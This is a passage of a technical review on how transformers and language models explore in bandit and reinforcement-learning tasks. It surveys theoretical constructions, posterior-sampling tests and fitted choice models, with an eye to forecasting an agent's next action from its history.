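Lin and colleagues also construct weights that make a transformer carry out specific algorithms. Two of the constructions are for linear bandits, in which each action has a known feature vector a and its average reward is the product of a with an unknown vector w. LinUCB, the upper confidence bound rule for this setting, estimates w by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large values) and scores each action as

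a·ŵ + α √( aᵀ (λI + Σ_j a_j a_jᵀ)⁻¹ a ),

where the sum runs over past actions and the square root is large for directions the agent has rarely tried. The transformer solves the regression by running a fast form of gradient descent from layer to layer, and the number of layers it needs grows roughly as √T. A similar construction for Thompson sampling also computes matrix square roots, which the rule needs to draw from a Gaussian posterior.

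The third construction is for UCB-VI, an algorithm for tasks with states. It estimates how actions change the state, adds a bonus for rarely tried actions, and plans backwards from the end of the episode. The transformer reproduces a softened version of UCB-VI exactly, using 2H + 8 layers for episodes of H steps. For 10-step episodes that is only 28 layers, but with 10 states, 4 actions and 100 episodes, the hidden layers must be on the order of 40 million units wide.

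LinUCB and UCB-VI take the action with the highest score, but both upper confidence bound constructions soften this rule by applying a softmax with a small temperature τ to the scores. These transformers end in a softmax, which gives every action a positive probability, so they can only approach a deterministic choice as τ goes to zero. A deterministic choice is also difficult to approximate because, when two scores are nearly equal, a tiny error can change which action is chosen.

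The softened version of UCB, unlike UCB itself, isn't fully predictable from the log. In the running example, UCB1 is certain to pick B, and a softened agent with τ = 0.1 picks it with probability 99.96%. After B fails twice more, its score is barely above A's (1.43 against 1.35), and the softened agent picks it only 69% of the time. An observer who treats the agent as ordinary UCB1 will be wrong the other 31% of the time. Softening adds most of its randomness when scores are close, which is when the agent is about to switch arms. At τ = 0.01 the same step is again almost certain, so the observer needs to know the trained network's temperature as well as the rule.

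### Whether training finds these weights

A construction shows only that suitable weights exist. In *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) object that the weights in Lin and colleagues' constructions are overly complicated and that no evidence shows training can find them. They instead start from weights that earlier experiments found in trained networks and ask why training produces those weights.

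Wang and colleagues study policy evaluation, in which the network estimates how much future reward a fixed policy will collect from each state. The weights make each layer carry out one step of temporal difference (TD) learning. A TD step moves the estimate for a state towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. They prove that the network's error vanishes as layers are added, and that these weights are a global minimum of the pretraining loss for two standard training methods. The second result helps explain why the weights appear in practice, but it doesn't prove that training reaches them, since a loss can have several global minima and gradient descent can stop elsewhere. The proof that the error vanishes uses an idealised prompt that lists every state with its true transition probabilities, which an agent learning from experience wouldn't have.

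Wang and colleagues use linear attention, which simplifies a transformer's attention by removing the softmax. In *Beyond Linear Attention*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove related results with the softmax included and with prompts made from sampled trajectories. Each layer then updates a state's value with a weighted sum of the TD errors in the history, giving more weight to transitions from similar states. One part of the remaining error shrinks as the number of layers grows, and another shrinks as the history gets longer.

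The proof requires each state to put more than (1 + γ)/2 of its attention on transitions from that same state, where γ is the discount on future rewards. With γ = 0.9, that share must be above 95%. The guaranteed improvement is then less than 5% per layer, so 15 layers are guaranteed to remove only about half the initial error. In Xie and colleagues' experiments with three-layer networks, training produced increasingly concentrated attention and weights with the predicted pattern of signs. They leave control, where the network has to choose actions, to future work. These results may help a monitor explain how a network computes values, but they don't determine which action the network will try next.

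Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, extend the constructions to methods that improve a policy. One is SARSA, which estimates the value of each action in each state as w·φ, where φ is a known feature vector and w the current parameters. From n steps of experience it computes

w_new = w + (α/n) Σ_i [ r_{i+1} + γ w·φ_{i+1} − w·φ_i ] φ_i.

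A single block of linear attention can do this exactly. The prompt contains the features and rewards of each transition, with w in the last column. One weight matrix compares each transition with w to get the TD error in brackets, and the other multiplies the error by the features φ_i. Attention then adds the results. A second construction implements actor-critic, which updates a policy and a value estimate together.

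Liang and Lai also prove that training can find these weights if they start close enough to a correct solution and the training tasks are varied enough. Under those conditions, an idealised form of gradient descent converges to a correct solution exponentially fast. The network learns from a teacher that computes the SARSA update, so the algorithm is already in the training targets. In experiments on 5,000 random tasks with 9 states and 4 actions, the weights started from small random values and still reached a cosine similarity of 1.000 with the construction, although the researchers had set to zero the parts of the matrices that the theory says are unnecessary. With nonlinear attention, a two-head network using ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) matched the teacher, but single-head ReLU and softmax networks did not.

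The block outputs new parameters, and ordinary code outside it turns them into values and chooses an action. In the SARSA experiments, this code uses epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1. A monitor that knows w and the code can therefore compute the most likely action exactly, but with four actions that prediction will be right at most 92.5% of the time. All the remaining randomness comes from the exploration rule, which the designers chose and the transformer did not learn.

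### Learned critics and pure exploration

Designers can also train a network to output Q-values, which estimate the future reward from taking each action and then continuing. Unlike a DPT's output, Q-values are not action probabilities, so the agent also needs a rule for choosing actions. Its choices are random if it samples from a softmax over the Q-values, but not if it always takes the action with the highest value. The posterior-sampling theorem doesn't determine which rule the agent uses, because a Q-value network is trained on a different target.

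This is important in pure exploration, where the agent gathers evidence to answer a question, such as which arm is best, and the rewards it collects along the way don't count. An in-context agent for this problem can use a learned critic Q_θ(D_t, a), which estimates how much action a will help it reach the right answer, and choose

a_{t+1} = argmax_a Q_θ(D_t, a).

Except for ties, the weights and the history determine the choice, so an observer with both can predict every exploratory action.

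In the running example, suppose the agent has two pulls left before it must name the better arm. If it had to choose now, it would name A and be right with probability 69.6%. Pulling B first raises this to 73.3%, because two successes on B would make B more likely to be the better arm. Pulling A first raises it only to 70.2%. An agent with an accurate critic therefore pulls B every time, whereas a Thompson sampler with the same history would pull B only 30% of the time.

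With one pull left, no single result from either arm can change the answer, so both actions have exactly the same value. A trained critic will still rate one slightly higher because of its approximation errors. A developer with the weights can compute which one, and so can fully predict a deterministic agent, but an outsider who knows only the ideal rule has to guess in ties like this one.

### Histories unlike the training data

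Lin and colleagues' constructions approximate their algorithms across a wide range of histories, but their training theorem covers only the pretraining distribution. They say the trained network may not match the expert outside that distribution. In their early experiments, networks generalised poorly when the reward distribution shifted or the run was longer than in training. Lee and colleagues, however, found that DPT's regret stayed low when they changed the amount of noise or replaced Gaussian rewards with rewards of 0 or 1.

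A monitor can't predict an agent's next action from low regret alone, because two agents can earn similar rewards while making different choices. For example, a two-armed version of Lee and colleagues' network might be trained on Gaussian rewards with a standard deviation of 0.3, then given the 0-or-1 rewards of the running example. It should pick B with a probability of about 23% if it still treats rewards as Gaussian, or 30% if it behaves like a Thompson sampler designed for 0-or-1 rewards. The theorem doesn't establish which it will do, because no training history consisted only of zeros and ones.

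Closed-loop interaction, in which the agent's actions become part of its next input, can make the problem worse. A small departure from the expert's rule leads to a history that the expert would have been less likely to produce, and the network may imitate less well there. In Lin and colleagues' analysis, the bound on the summed distance between action distributions grows in proportion to T, but the bound on lost reward grows as T². A monitor that receives the true history at every step doesn't accumulate errors in its own input, but its predictions still depend on the agent following the assumed rule on that history.

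Liang and Lai's networks closely tracked the teacher algorithm when run in a closed loop on 100 unseen tasks. On a cliff-walking task of a different kind, the SARSA network matched the teacher's result to two decimal places. These results are expected if the trained weights equal the construction, because the network then carries out the same update on any input in the right format, whether or not it resembles the training data. Recovering the weights is therefore much stronger evidence than a low training loss, but so far researchers have shown it only for very small networks whose correct weights they already knew.

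A monitor that forecasts an agent's next action by running a known rule relies on the agent following that rule on the histories it encounters in deployment. Knowing that a transformer can represent Thompson sampling doesn't help much, because the same architecture can also represent softened UCB and many other rules. Knowing that training finds the rule helps on histories common in the training data, which probably include the short ones at the start of a task. A monitor that can run the agent's own network on the same history needs none of these three claims.

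## Tests of whether trained transformers behave as posterior samplers

An ideal Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) is a posterior sampler, but a real one learns from limited data. Chen and colleagues tested whether small trained networks behave as posterior samplers, and the networks failed almost every test. But the tests can detect very small departures from posterior sampling, so a forecaster who wants to use Thompson sampling to approximate the network also needs to know how much the action probabilities of the two differ.

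### Two conditions that every posterior sampler meets

Chen and colleagues define a posterior sampler purely by its behaviour. Let θ stand for the unknown facts about the task, such as each arm's success rate. A network behaves as a posterior sampler if some prior over θ and some fixed rule K(a | θ) reproduce its action probabilities for every history:

π(a | D_t) = ∫ K(a | θ) p(θ | D_t) dθ.

The history can affect the choice only through the posterior p(θ | D_t). If K always picks the best arm for a given θ, this is Thompson sampling. The definition also covers a network that imitates another agent without knowing which task it is in. K is then that agent's policy in task θ.

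One consequence of posterior sampling is sufficient-statistic invariance. If each reward depends only on the arm and on θ, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of each reward, so the order of the pulls does not matter. For rewards of 0 or 1, and for Gaussian rewards with a known variance, the posterior depends only on how often the agent has pulled each arm and on each arm's total reward. These numbers are a sufficient statistic, meaning that the rest of the history adds no information about θ. Two histories with the same counts and totals must therefore lead to the same action probabilities.

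In the running example, arm A has 8 successes in 12 pulls and arm B has 1 in 2. A Thompson sampler with uniform priors picks B with probability 0.304 whether B's success came first or last, while an agent that gives recent results more weight would pick B more often if the success came last. With Gaussian rewards, a posterior sampler must also treat an arm that gave rewards of 0.4 and 0.6 the same as one that gave 0 and 1.

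The other consequence is the martingale property. Suppose the network extends its own history by predicting further actions and rewards. Averaged over these imagined continuations, its probability of picking an arm must equal its current probability:

E[ π(a | D_{t+m}) | D_t ] = π(a | D_t).

This holds because π(a | D_t) is the expected value of K(a | θ) given the history. Averaging later expectations over all possible continuations of that history gives the current expectation, so a Bayesian's expected change in belief is zero.

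In the example, a success on one more pull of B would raise the probability of picking B next from 30.4% to 44.5%, and a failure would lower it to 16.2%. Under uniform priors the two results are equally likely, so the average probability is still 30.4%. If the agent instead assigned B a 70% chance of success, the average would be 36.0%, and the property would not hold.

UCB1 meets the invariance condition, since its scores use only the counts and averages, but it fails the martingale condition. It picks B now with certainty but would return to A after enough failures, so its probability of picking B later, averaged over possible histories, is below 100%. Any deterministic agent that might later switch arms fails for the same reason.

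### Earlier tests on recurrent agents and language models

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compares exact Bayesian solutions with recurrent networks, which carry a memory state from one step to the next. The networks were trained on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandit tasks, each lasting 20 steps. In the prediction tasks, their outputs were almost identical to those of the Bayesian solutions.

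Mikulik and colleagues also trained a separate network to translate one agent's memory states into the other's. The Bayesian agent's states were enough to reproduce the trained agent's outputs, but the reverse translation was sometimes inaccurate. They suspect that the trained memory keeps more than the sufficient statistic. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give a Bayesian agent the same evidence, but they may leave the trained network in different states.

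Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) introduced the martingale test in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They gave language models, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 50 random zeros and ones and had them continue the sequence. Over 25 further symbols, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor; GPT-4 was the main exception. Over 100 symbols, more models fell outside it. With Gaussian numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated in the main test.

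Falck and colleagues point out that small errors accumulate along a continuation. If a model makes an error with probability p at each step, it makes at least one error in m steps with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m. For p = 1%, that is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. A long continuation can therefore fail the test even when the single predictions, which next-action forecasting depends on, are each nearly right.

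### The experiments on decision-pretrained networks

Chen and colleagues applied both conditions to action probabilities. They trained networks with four layers and 32-dimensional embeddings on three kinds of bandit. The Gaussian and Bernoulli (0-or-1 reward) bandits had five arms and histories of up to 500 steps. The linear bandits had ten arms, each described by two features, and histories of up to 200 steps. Training used 80,000 tasks for each kind of five-armed bandit and 800,000 for the linear bandits.

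DPT predicts no rewards, so it can't simulate its own future. Chen and colleagues therefore added two variants with an extra output for rewards. DPT′ learns to predict the best arm and that arm's reward, while GDPT learns to predict the next action and reward in histories that Thompson sampling produced.

The invariance tests change a history without changing its sufficient statistic. Sorting puts the steps in ascending order of reward, so the running example would begin with its five failures and end with its nine successes. Reward replacement keeps the actions but gives each arm new rewards that are scattered around its old average and have the same total, so it can't be used when rewards must be 0 or 1. For each test, the researchers sampled 5,000 tasks with one history each and compared the network's action probabilities before and after the change. Some histories came from the network's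 own play and others from a separate data collector.

For each martingale test, they fixed one starting history, generated 5,000 continuations of 50 to 450 steps, and compared the average final probabilities with the current ones. Both kinds of test use Hotelling's statistic,

T² = N · d̄ᵀ S⁻¹ d̄,

where N is the number of comparisons, d̄ is the average difference in probability for each arm, and S is the covariance matrix of the differences. The calculation omits one arm because the probabilities sum to 1. A large T² means that the average difference is large relative to its sampling error.

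| Network | Learns to predict | Invariance tests failed | Martingale tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPT | Best arm | 56 of 56 | Not testable |
| DPT′ | Best arm and its reward | 56 of 56 | 80 of 80 |
| GDPT | Next action and reward under Thompson sampling | 56 of 56 | 78 of 80 |

Both exceptions are in the Bernoulli bandit, with p-values of 0.099 and 0.094. Five other tests in the same group of 15 have p-values between 0.013 and 0.042, which is weak evidence given so many tests. Most of the other p-values are far smaller, often below 10⁻³⁰⁰.

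To test whether sensitivity to order caused the failures, Chen and colleagues rebuilt DPT and DPT′ so that order could not matter. They removed the positional encoding (which marks each item's position), let every step attend to every other, and averaged the results. Sorting then no longer changed the action probabilities in the Gaussian bandit. The rebuilt models still failed all the reward-replacement tests, and DPT′ still failed all the martingale tests, so order sensitivity can't be the main cause.

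### How much the rejections reveal about the size of the error

With 5,000 comparisons, a modest effect can produce a tiny p-value. For DPT on Gaussian histories of 50 steps from a separate collector, sorting gave a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹². With five arms, this corresponds to a T² of about 525 and an average shift of 0.32 standard deviations along the combination of arms where the shift is clearest. If the differences had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, that would be an average shift of about 1 point. The tests reject at the 5% level once the shift exceeds about 0.04 standard deviations.

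The invariance tests can also miss large errors, because they average over tasks before comparing the results. Every arm in the Gaussian and Bernoulli bandits has the same prior, so a network that treated the arm labels alike would give each arm an average probability of 20%, both before and after sorting. It would pass even if sorting greatly changed its choice in each individual task. The failures in these bandits therefore show that sorting systematically favours some labels. The tests don't measure how far off a typical forecast would be.

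The altered histories are also unlike those a monitor would normally see. If all orders were equally likely, only one in 2,002 arrangements of nine successes and five failures would put every failure first. In the Gaussian bandit, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3, while the replacement noise has a standard deviation of nearly 0.6. An exact posterior sampler ignores this extra scatter because it treats the variance as known. But training puts little pressure on a network to handle such histories correctly, so it could fail these tests and still stay close to Thompson sampling in ordinary play.

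The sorting test is fair only if the network implicitly assumes that the arms' payouts stay the same. A Bayesian who believed that payouts drift should give recent results more weight, and so could fail the test while being a good posterior sampler for drifting bandits. Chen and colleagues attach this condition to their conclusion about DPT. They argue that the variants meet it by construction because their reward outputs are Gaussian, but a Gaussian output fixes only the shape of each prediction, and the prediction can still depend on the order of the history. If a network fails the test, forecasts that assume ordinary Thompson sampling are wrong whether or not the network assumes drift.

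DPT′ could fail the martingale test even if its action probabilities matched Thompson sampling exactly, because its reward output is trained on the best arm's rewards. When it simulates a reward for B, it may predict the reward B would give if B were the best arm. In the running example, a perfectly trained network of this kind would predict that B succeeds 73% of the time instead of 50%. Its average probability of picking B would then rise from 30.4% to 32.2% after one simulated step.

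GDPT avoids this problem because it learns from the rewards of whichever arm came next. But in the Gaussian bandit, the true averages are uniformly distributed, while the training histories come from a Gaussian form of Thompson sampling. Because of this mismatch, even an ideal GDPT could combine actions based on one prior with rewards based on another. The Bernoulli bandit appears to have no such mismatch, and both passes and the weakest rejections occur there, mostly from starting histories of 50 steps. From 200 steps onwards, GDPT fails decisively in that bandit too, so its departure from posterior sampling seems real.

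### What total variation distance means for a forecaster

The error that matters to a forecaster is the difference between the network's probabilities π and Thompson sampling's probabilities q on ordinary histories. Total variation distance measures it as

TV(π, q) = ½ Σ_a |π(a) − q(a)|.

This distance is also the largest possible error in the forecast probability of any set of actions. If the distance is 0.05, a 30% forecast for "some arm other than A" is off by at most 5 percentage points.

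Chen and colleagues plot the distance between each network and Thompson sampling but don't quote values when discussing it. They report that the distance stays above zero for DPT′ and GDPT in the Gaussian bandit when the networks act on histories from a separate collector. Some of this gap may come from a mismatch between the Thompson sampler's Gaussian prior and the uniform training tasks, as in Lee and colleagues' comparison.

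The effect on the forecast depends on how close the two leading arms' probabilities are. Suppose the network picks B in the running example with probability 35.4% instead of 30.4%, a distance of 0.05. A forecaster who assumes Thompson sampling still predicts A and is right 64.6% of the time, the highest accuracy possible against this network. The extra log loss is less than 0.01 bits. The forecaster predicts the less likely arm only if the distance exceeds half the gap between the two leading probabilities, or 0.196 here. At a distance of 0.2, B is slightly more likely than A, and the forecaster is right 49.6% of the time while expecting 69.6%.

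The distance can be small even when the error about a rare action is large. If Thompson sampling gives a dangerous arm a probability of 1% and the network gives it 5%, the distance may be only 0.04, but a forecaster that relies on Thompson sampling underestimates the probability of that action by a factor of five. This matters most when monitoring for exploratory actions, which become rare as evidence accumulates.

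In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) replied to Falck and colleagues that failing an invariance or martingale test rules out exact Bayesian prediction but does not show that the predictions are poor. They gave Qwen2.5 models 256 random symbols and compared each model's forecast of the next symbol with the exact Bayesian forecast. The average total variation distance between the two forecasts was about 0.04 with two possible symbols and 0.08 with four for the 7-billion-parameter model, and about 0.03 and 0.06 for the 14-billion-parameter model. These figures include an adjustment that mixes in 1% of a uniform forecast.

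The same researchers traced much of the order sensitivity to positional encoding. Resetting the position signals inside the 7B model reduced the variation between orderings about 21-fold but made its predictions slightly worse. On multiple-choice questions, when the worked examples in the prompt were shuffled, the probability of the correct answer varied with an average standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, and the top answer usually stayed the same. These results show that a model can clearly violate exact Bayesian rules and still make forecasts close to Bayesian ones. However, the models were predicting symbols and answers, so the figures are only a rough guide to an agent choosing actions.

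A developer with access to an agent's action probabilities could measure this distance for outside monitors, who have only the log and need to know how much to trust a Thompson sampling forecast.

### Why similar regret doesn't mean similar actions

In the Gaussian bandit, GDPT's regret closely followed Thompson sampling's even though its action probabilities differed and it failed the tests. Regret can't detect such differences because it depends only on how often the agent pulls each arm:

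Regret = Σ_a Δ_a · E[N_a],

where Δ_a is how much less arm a pays on average than the best arm, and N_a is the number of times the agent pulls it. The order of the pulls does not appear in the formula, and arms that are almost as good as the best add almost nothing.

Suppose one agent alternates strictly between two arms and another chooses between them by tossing a fair coin at every step. Over an even number of steps, both pull each arm half the time on average, so their expected regret is identical. An observer can predict all of the alternating agent's actions but only half of the coin-tossing agent's. The total variation distance between their next-action distributions is 0.5 at every step.

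Mikulik and colleagues faced the same problem in their bandit experiments, because several policies can be optimal for the same bandit. They therefore compared the rewards that the trained and Bayes-optimal agents collected, not the agents' action probabilities. The rewards were nearly equal. The researchers concluded that the agents behave almost indistinguishably, but the evidence for this is stronger for prediction tasks, where they compared the forecasts themselves, than for bandits.

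A Bayes-optimal agent also differs from a posterior sampler because it chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, including the value of what it would learn. Mikulik and colleagues' reference agent does this by computing a score called a Gittins index for each arm and always choosing the arm with the highest score. In the running example, a Bayes-optimal agent with two pulls left would be certain to pick A, because even a success on B would raise B's estimated success rate only to 0.6, below A's 0.643. A Thompson sampler would still pick B 30% of the time.

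### Which rule a trained network might follow instead

Failing the tests doesn't show which rule a network follows. Chen and colleagues compared their networks only with Thompson sampling, so their results don't show whether the networks behave more like UCB. A direct test would use arms with equal averages and different numbers of pulls. If B succeeds once more in the running example, it has 2 successes in 3 pulls and A has 8 in 12, so both average 0.667. UCB1 would always pick B, while Thompson sampling with uniform priors would pick it 44.5% of the time and softmax 50%. Querying a network many times on histories like this one would distinguish UCB from the other two rules.

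*Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) found that trained transformers acted more greedily than UCB and Thompson sampling. The transformers also had lower regret over 100 steps, including on bandits with 20 arms. UCB and Thompson sampling started without knowledge of the training tasks, so the transformers' better prior could by itself explain why they looked greedier. Whatever the cause, a forecaster who models such a network as a generic Thompson sampler would overestimate how much it explores.

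The same researchers show that the ideal rule depends on the training loss. Suppose an agent has to set a price, and the evidence gives a 70% chance that the best price is 10 and a 30% chance that it is 20. A network that minimises log loss on the best price learns to choose 10 or 20 with those probabilities, which is posterior sampling. With squared error it learns to choose the average, 13, and with absolute error the median, 10. The last two rules are deterministic and include no deliberate exploration. Wang, Pan and colleagues prove that in some tasks, an agent that follows the squared-error rule exactly never learns enough, and its regret grows in proportion to time.

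Their trained networks did not get stuck in this way. Wang, Pan and colleagues suggest that the networks' small deviations from the ideal rule acted as exploration. If so, someone who knows the ideal rule can predict most of a network's actions but still miss the exploratory ones, because those come from that network's own approximation errors.

Training directly for reward leads towards the Bayes-optimal rule instead, at least in the small tasks that Mikulik and colleagues studied. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes modified training that makes agents sensitive to risk or to their own lack of knowledge. Two agents with the same training tasks and the same history can therefore explore differently because they were trained for different objectives.

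## Models of exploration strategy fitted to language models' choices

An observer who can't run an agent's network can still estimate its exploration rule from the log. The method comes from psychology, where researchers usually have only people's choices. They write a formula that turns a history into choice probabilities, find the weights that best explain past choices, and test the formula on choices that weren't used to fit it. Several groups have done this for language models, mostly to compare them with humans, but the results also show how well such a formula predicts the next choice.

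### From a log of choices to a choice rule

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, use a formula with two stages. The first turns the rewards from each arm into an estimated average Q and a standard deviation S, which measures how uncertain that estimate is. After a reward r, the estimate for the chosen arm moves by

κ (r − Q), where κ = S² / (S² + σ²),

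and σ² is the variance of the rewards. The arm's S² then shrinks by the factor 1 − κ. A reward from a little-known arm therefore moves its estimate a long way, and a reward from a familiar arm hardly moves it.

The second stage turns these numbers into a choice. For two arms, one version is

P(arm 1) = Φ( w₁V + w₂RU + w₃V/TU ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. V = Q₁ − Q₂ is the value difference, RU = S₁ − S₂ is the relative uncertainty, and TU = √(S₁² + S₂²) is the total uncertainty. Fitting means estimating the three weights.

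The weight w₂ captures directed exploration, in which the agent favours the arm it knows less about. Random exploration is variation in choice that doesn't depend on which arm is less known. If w₁ and w₃ are small and w₂ is zero, the choice is close to a coin toss. With a large w₃, the agent chooses erratically while both arms are unfamiliar and more consistently as it learns. Thompson sampling with normally distributed beliefs is exactly the case where w₃ = 1 and the other weights are zero. In the running example, the normal approximation gives arm A a probability of 71%, against the exact 69.6%. A noisy version of UCB has a positive w₂ instead. Directed exploration makes choices easier to predict, because the forecaster can tell from the log which arm the agent knows less about, while random exploration reduces the highest accuracy any forecaster can reach.

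Researchers fit the weights by looking for values that give a high likelihood, which is the product of the probabilities the rule assigns to the agent's actual choices. Zhang and colleagues use a Bayesian version that estimates weights for each group of agents while letting individuals differ. They then score the rule by predicting the choices of one person, or one run of a model, from weights estimated on all the others. Each prediction uses the true history up to that step, which a monitor would also have.

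The score is the log loss with its sign reversed, so its exponential is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the rule gave to the choices actually made. Guessing between two arms gives 50%. These averages are lower than top-1 accuracy. For example, a calibrated forecaster who always gives one of the two arms a 70% probability is right 70% of the time but has an average of 54%.

### Language models, people and algorithms on the same tasks

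The simpler of the two tasks in this comparison has two arms and ten rounds per game. Each arm's true average is drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points. Zhang and colleagues ran each language model for 300 games and took human data from an earlier experiment with 45 people. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-flash and DeepSeek-V3 with and without an instruction to think out loud. They also tested the reasoning models o3-mini, Gemini-2.5-flash and DeepSeek-R1.

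To compare the fitted weights, suppose the first pull of a game yields 5 points. The estimate for that arm is then 4.5 with a standard deviation of 3.0, while the untried arm remains at 0 with a standard deviation of 10. The table's second column gives the probability that each agent tries the untried arm next, calculated from the group's average weights. The last two columns give the held-out scores as average probabilities, first for a rule that uses only the value difference and then for the best of the four rules the researchers fitted.

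| Agent | Tries the other arm next | Value-only rule | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20% | 68.0% | 68.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, thinking out loud | 28% | 71.7% | 71.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9% | 72.5% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3, thinking out loud | 87% | 66.2% | 73.1% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 97% | 70.0% | 83.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | over 99.9% | 69.8% | 84.5% |
| Humans | 69% | 67.5% | 72.0% |
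| Thompson sampling | – | 79.8% | 80.3% |
| UCB | – | 89.0% | 89.5% |

Reasoning changes both what the models do and how well a simple formula predicts their choices. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, without reasoning, tend to stay with an arm that has just given a reward, and accounting for uncertainty barely improves the forecast. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons, almost always checks the other arm. The value-only rule misses this because it ignores uncertainty, so the best rule improves on it substantially. R1's accuracy figure probably understates how well the best rule works, because no rule of this kind can do better than 50% on the first choice of a game. If the score includes that choice, accuracy on the other nine choices averages about 90%.

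Zhang and colleagues also report exploitation rates, which measure how often an agent takes the arm with the best record. For the language models, this rate ranges from 84% to 96% with two arms, and it is roughly the top-1 accuracy of a forecaster who always names that arm. The held-out scores pool exploratory and greedy choices, so they don't measure how well the fitted rules predict exploratory choices alone.

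The second task has four arms whose average payouts drift over 300 rounds. Here the exploitation rates of the language models fall to between 65% and 84%. The fitted rule is a softmax over

Q + φS + ρ·[same arm as last time],

multiplied by an inverse temperature. The bonus φ measures directed exploration, and ρ a tendency to repeat. Humans have a φ of 0.88, so they favour uncertain arms. Every language model has a negative value, from −2.5 for DeepSeek-R1 to −10.5 for GPT-4o-mini when it thinks out loud. Several nevertheless earned about as much as the humans did.

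UCB adds a bonus for uncertainty by design and also comes out at about −10 on this task, so the negative values don't show that the models avoid uncertainty. UCB's weight is probably negative because the first stage of the formula assumes the agent knows that payouts drift and so becomes less sure of any arm it hasn't tried recently. The UCB baseline treats payouts as fixed, so it neglects arms that the formula counts as highly uncertain. Language models that average over their whole history would produce the same pattern, and the tested models, like UCB, committed most heavily to one arm around round 50. A forecaster who makes a wrong assumption about how the agent learns can therefore get a weight with the wrong sign.

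A fitted rule also treats any behavior it fails to explain as random. When Zhang and colleagues varied the sampling temperature of the non-reasoning models, the estimated weights hardly changed. Raising the temperature should have increased the "random exploration" if token sampling were its main source. Much of the apparent randomness may instead be a consistent response to details of the history that the rule omits, and a better forecaster could in principle predict it.

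A further analysis used a fitted model in which the noise on each arm's estimate shrinks as (k + 1)^−α, where k is the number of times the agent has pulled the arm. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-flash had an α near zero, so their choices stay about as noisy as evidence accumulates. Gemini-2.5-flash had an α of 0.29 without reasoning and 0.39 with it. At 0.39, a hundred pulls of an arm reduce the noise to about a sixth of its starting level, so the agent becomes more predictable as the game goes on.

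### Greedy, repetitive and frequency-driven choice

Early evidence indicated that language models explore badly. In 2024, *Can large language models explore in-context?* tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a five-armed bandit in which one arm gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 permanently stopped choosing the best arm in more than 60% of 500-round runs. Other configurations spread their choices almost evenly over the arms throughout. The only configuration that explored well combined GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a ready-made summary of each arm's results and step-by-step reasoning.

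Newer models need less help on simple tasks. In Zhang and colleagues' longer version of the two-armed task, reasoning models came close to UCB's regret over 300 rounds when given the raw list of results. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, though, and they differ enough from one another that the fitted weights need to be refitted for any newer model.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied smaller models from Google's Gemma 2 family. With ten arms, 50 steps and step-by-step reasoning, the 2-billion-parameter model tried 40% of the arms on average, and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried 65%. Without reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. With 20 arms, even the largest model tried 45%. Coverage stopped growing after about ten steps. From then on, a forecaster can concentrate on the arms the agent has already tried and will rarely be wrong,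 because the agent seldom tries a new one.

Schmied and colleagues also tested whether models choose an arm because it has been the most rewarding or because it appears most often in the history. These habits usually look the same, because an agent that prefers the most rewarding arm tends to choose it often. The researchers separated them by writing artificial histories with randomly chosen actions and repeating the last action up to 100 times, regardless of its reward. The smallest model picked the most frequent arm 96% of the time, while the 27-billion-parameter model did so 14% of the time and mostly took the most rewarding arm instead. A forecaster could predict the small model's choices on such histories by counting actions and ignoring rewards, but this method would fail on the larger model.

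The models' written reasoning is a poor guide to how they explore. Schmied and colleagues found that 87% of the models' rationales were correct, but even with a correct rationale, the models took the greedy action about 60% of the time. Further training by reinforcement learning increased exploration, so an observer who had fitted a strategy to the original models' choices would have to refit it.

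In *TextBandit*, Lim, Damerla and colleagues (2025) gave four small open models only verbal feedback, such as "you earned a token". They report that Qwen3-4B chose the best arm 89.2% of the time and the other three models 25% to 38% of the time. These figures are doubtful. Each model's rate equals its total reward divided by 12,500, the number of choices in 500 runs of 25 steps, yet the best arm in the two-armed version paid only 65% of the time. Lim and colleagues may have reported the same quantity as both total reward and best-arm choices. They also remark, without measuring it, that models tend to keep exploiting whichever option they picked first, which agrees with the other studies.

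The most detailed fit is in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026). The task has four buttons that light up red or green. One lights up red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The agent samples buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with up to three buttons unavailable in each round, and then names the biased one. Sampling earns no reward, so the task is pure exploration.

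Their choice rule is again a softmax, applied to the sum of four terms for each button. The first is the accumulated evidence that the button is biased, multiplied by a gain that grows during the game. This evidence term has its own memory setting, which can give more weight to early or recent results. The other terms are a fixed preference for certain buttons, a bonus γ for the button chosen last, and a penalty for unavailable buttons. If four available buttons are otherwise equal, γ = 1 raises the chance of repeating the last choice from 25% to 48%, and γ = 2 raises it to 71%.

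For all 38 agents and conditions, this rule predicted held-out choices better than a baseline that used only how often the agent picks each button. The average gain was 6.29 log units per game. A game has 9.5 choices on average, including the final answer, so the rule assigned the actual choice almost twice the baseline's probability. Some of that gain may come from the rule's use of which buttons were unavailable, information that would be available to any monitor.

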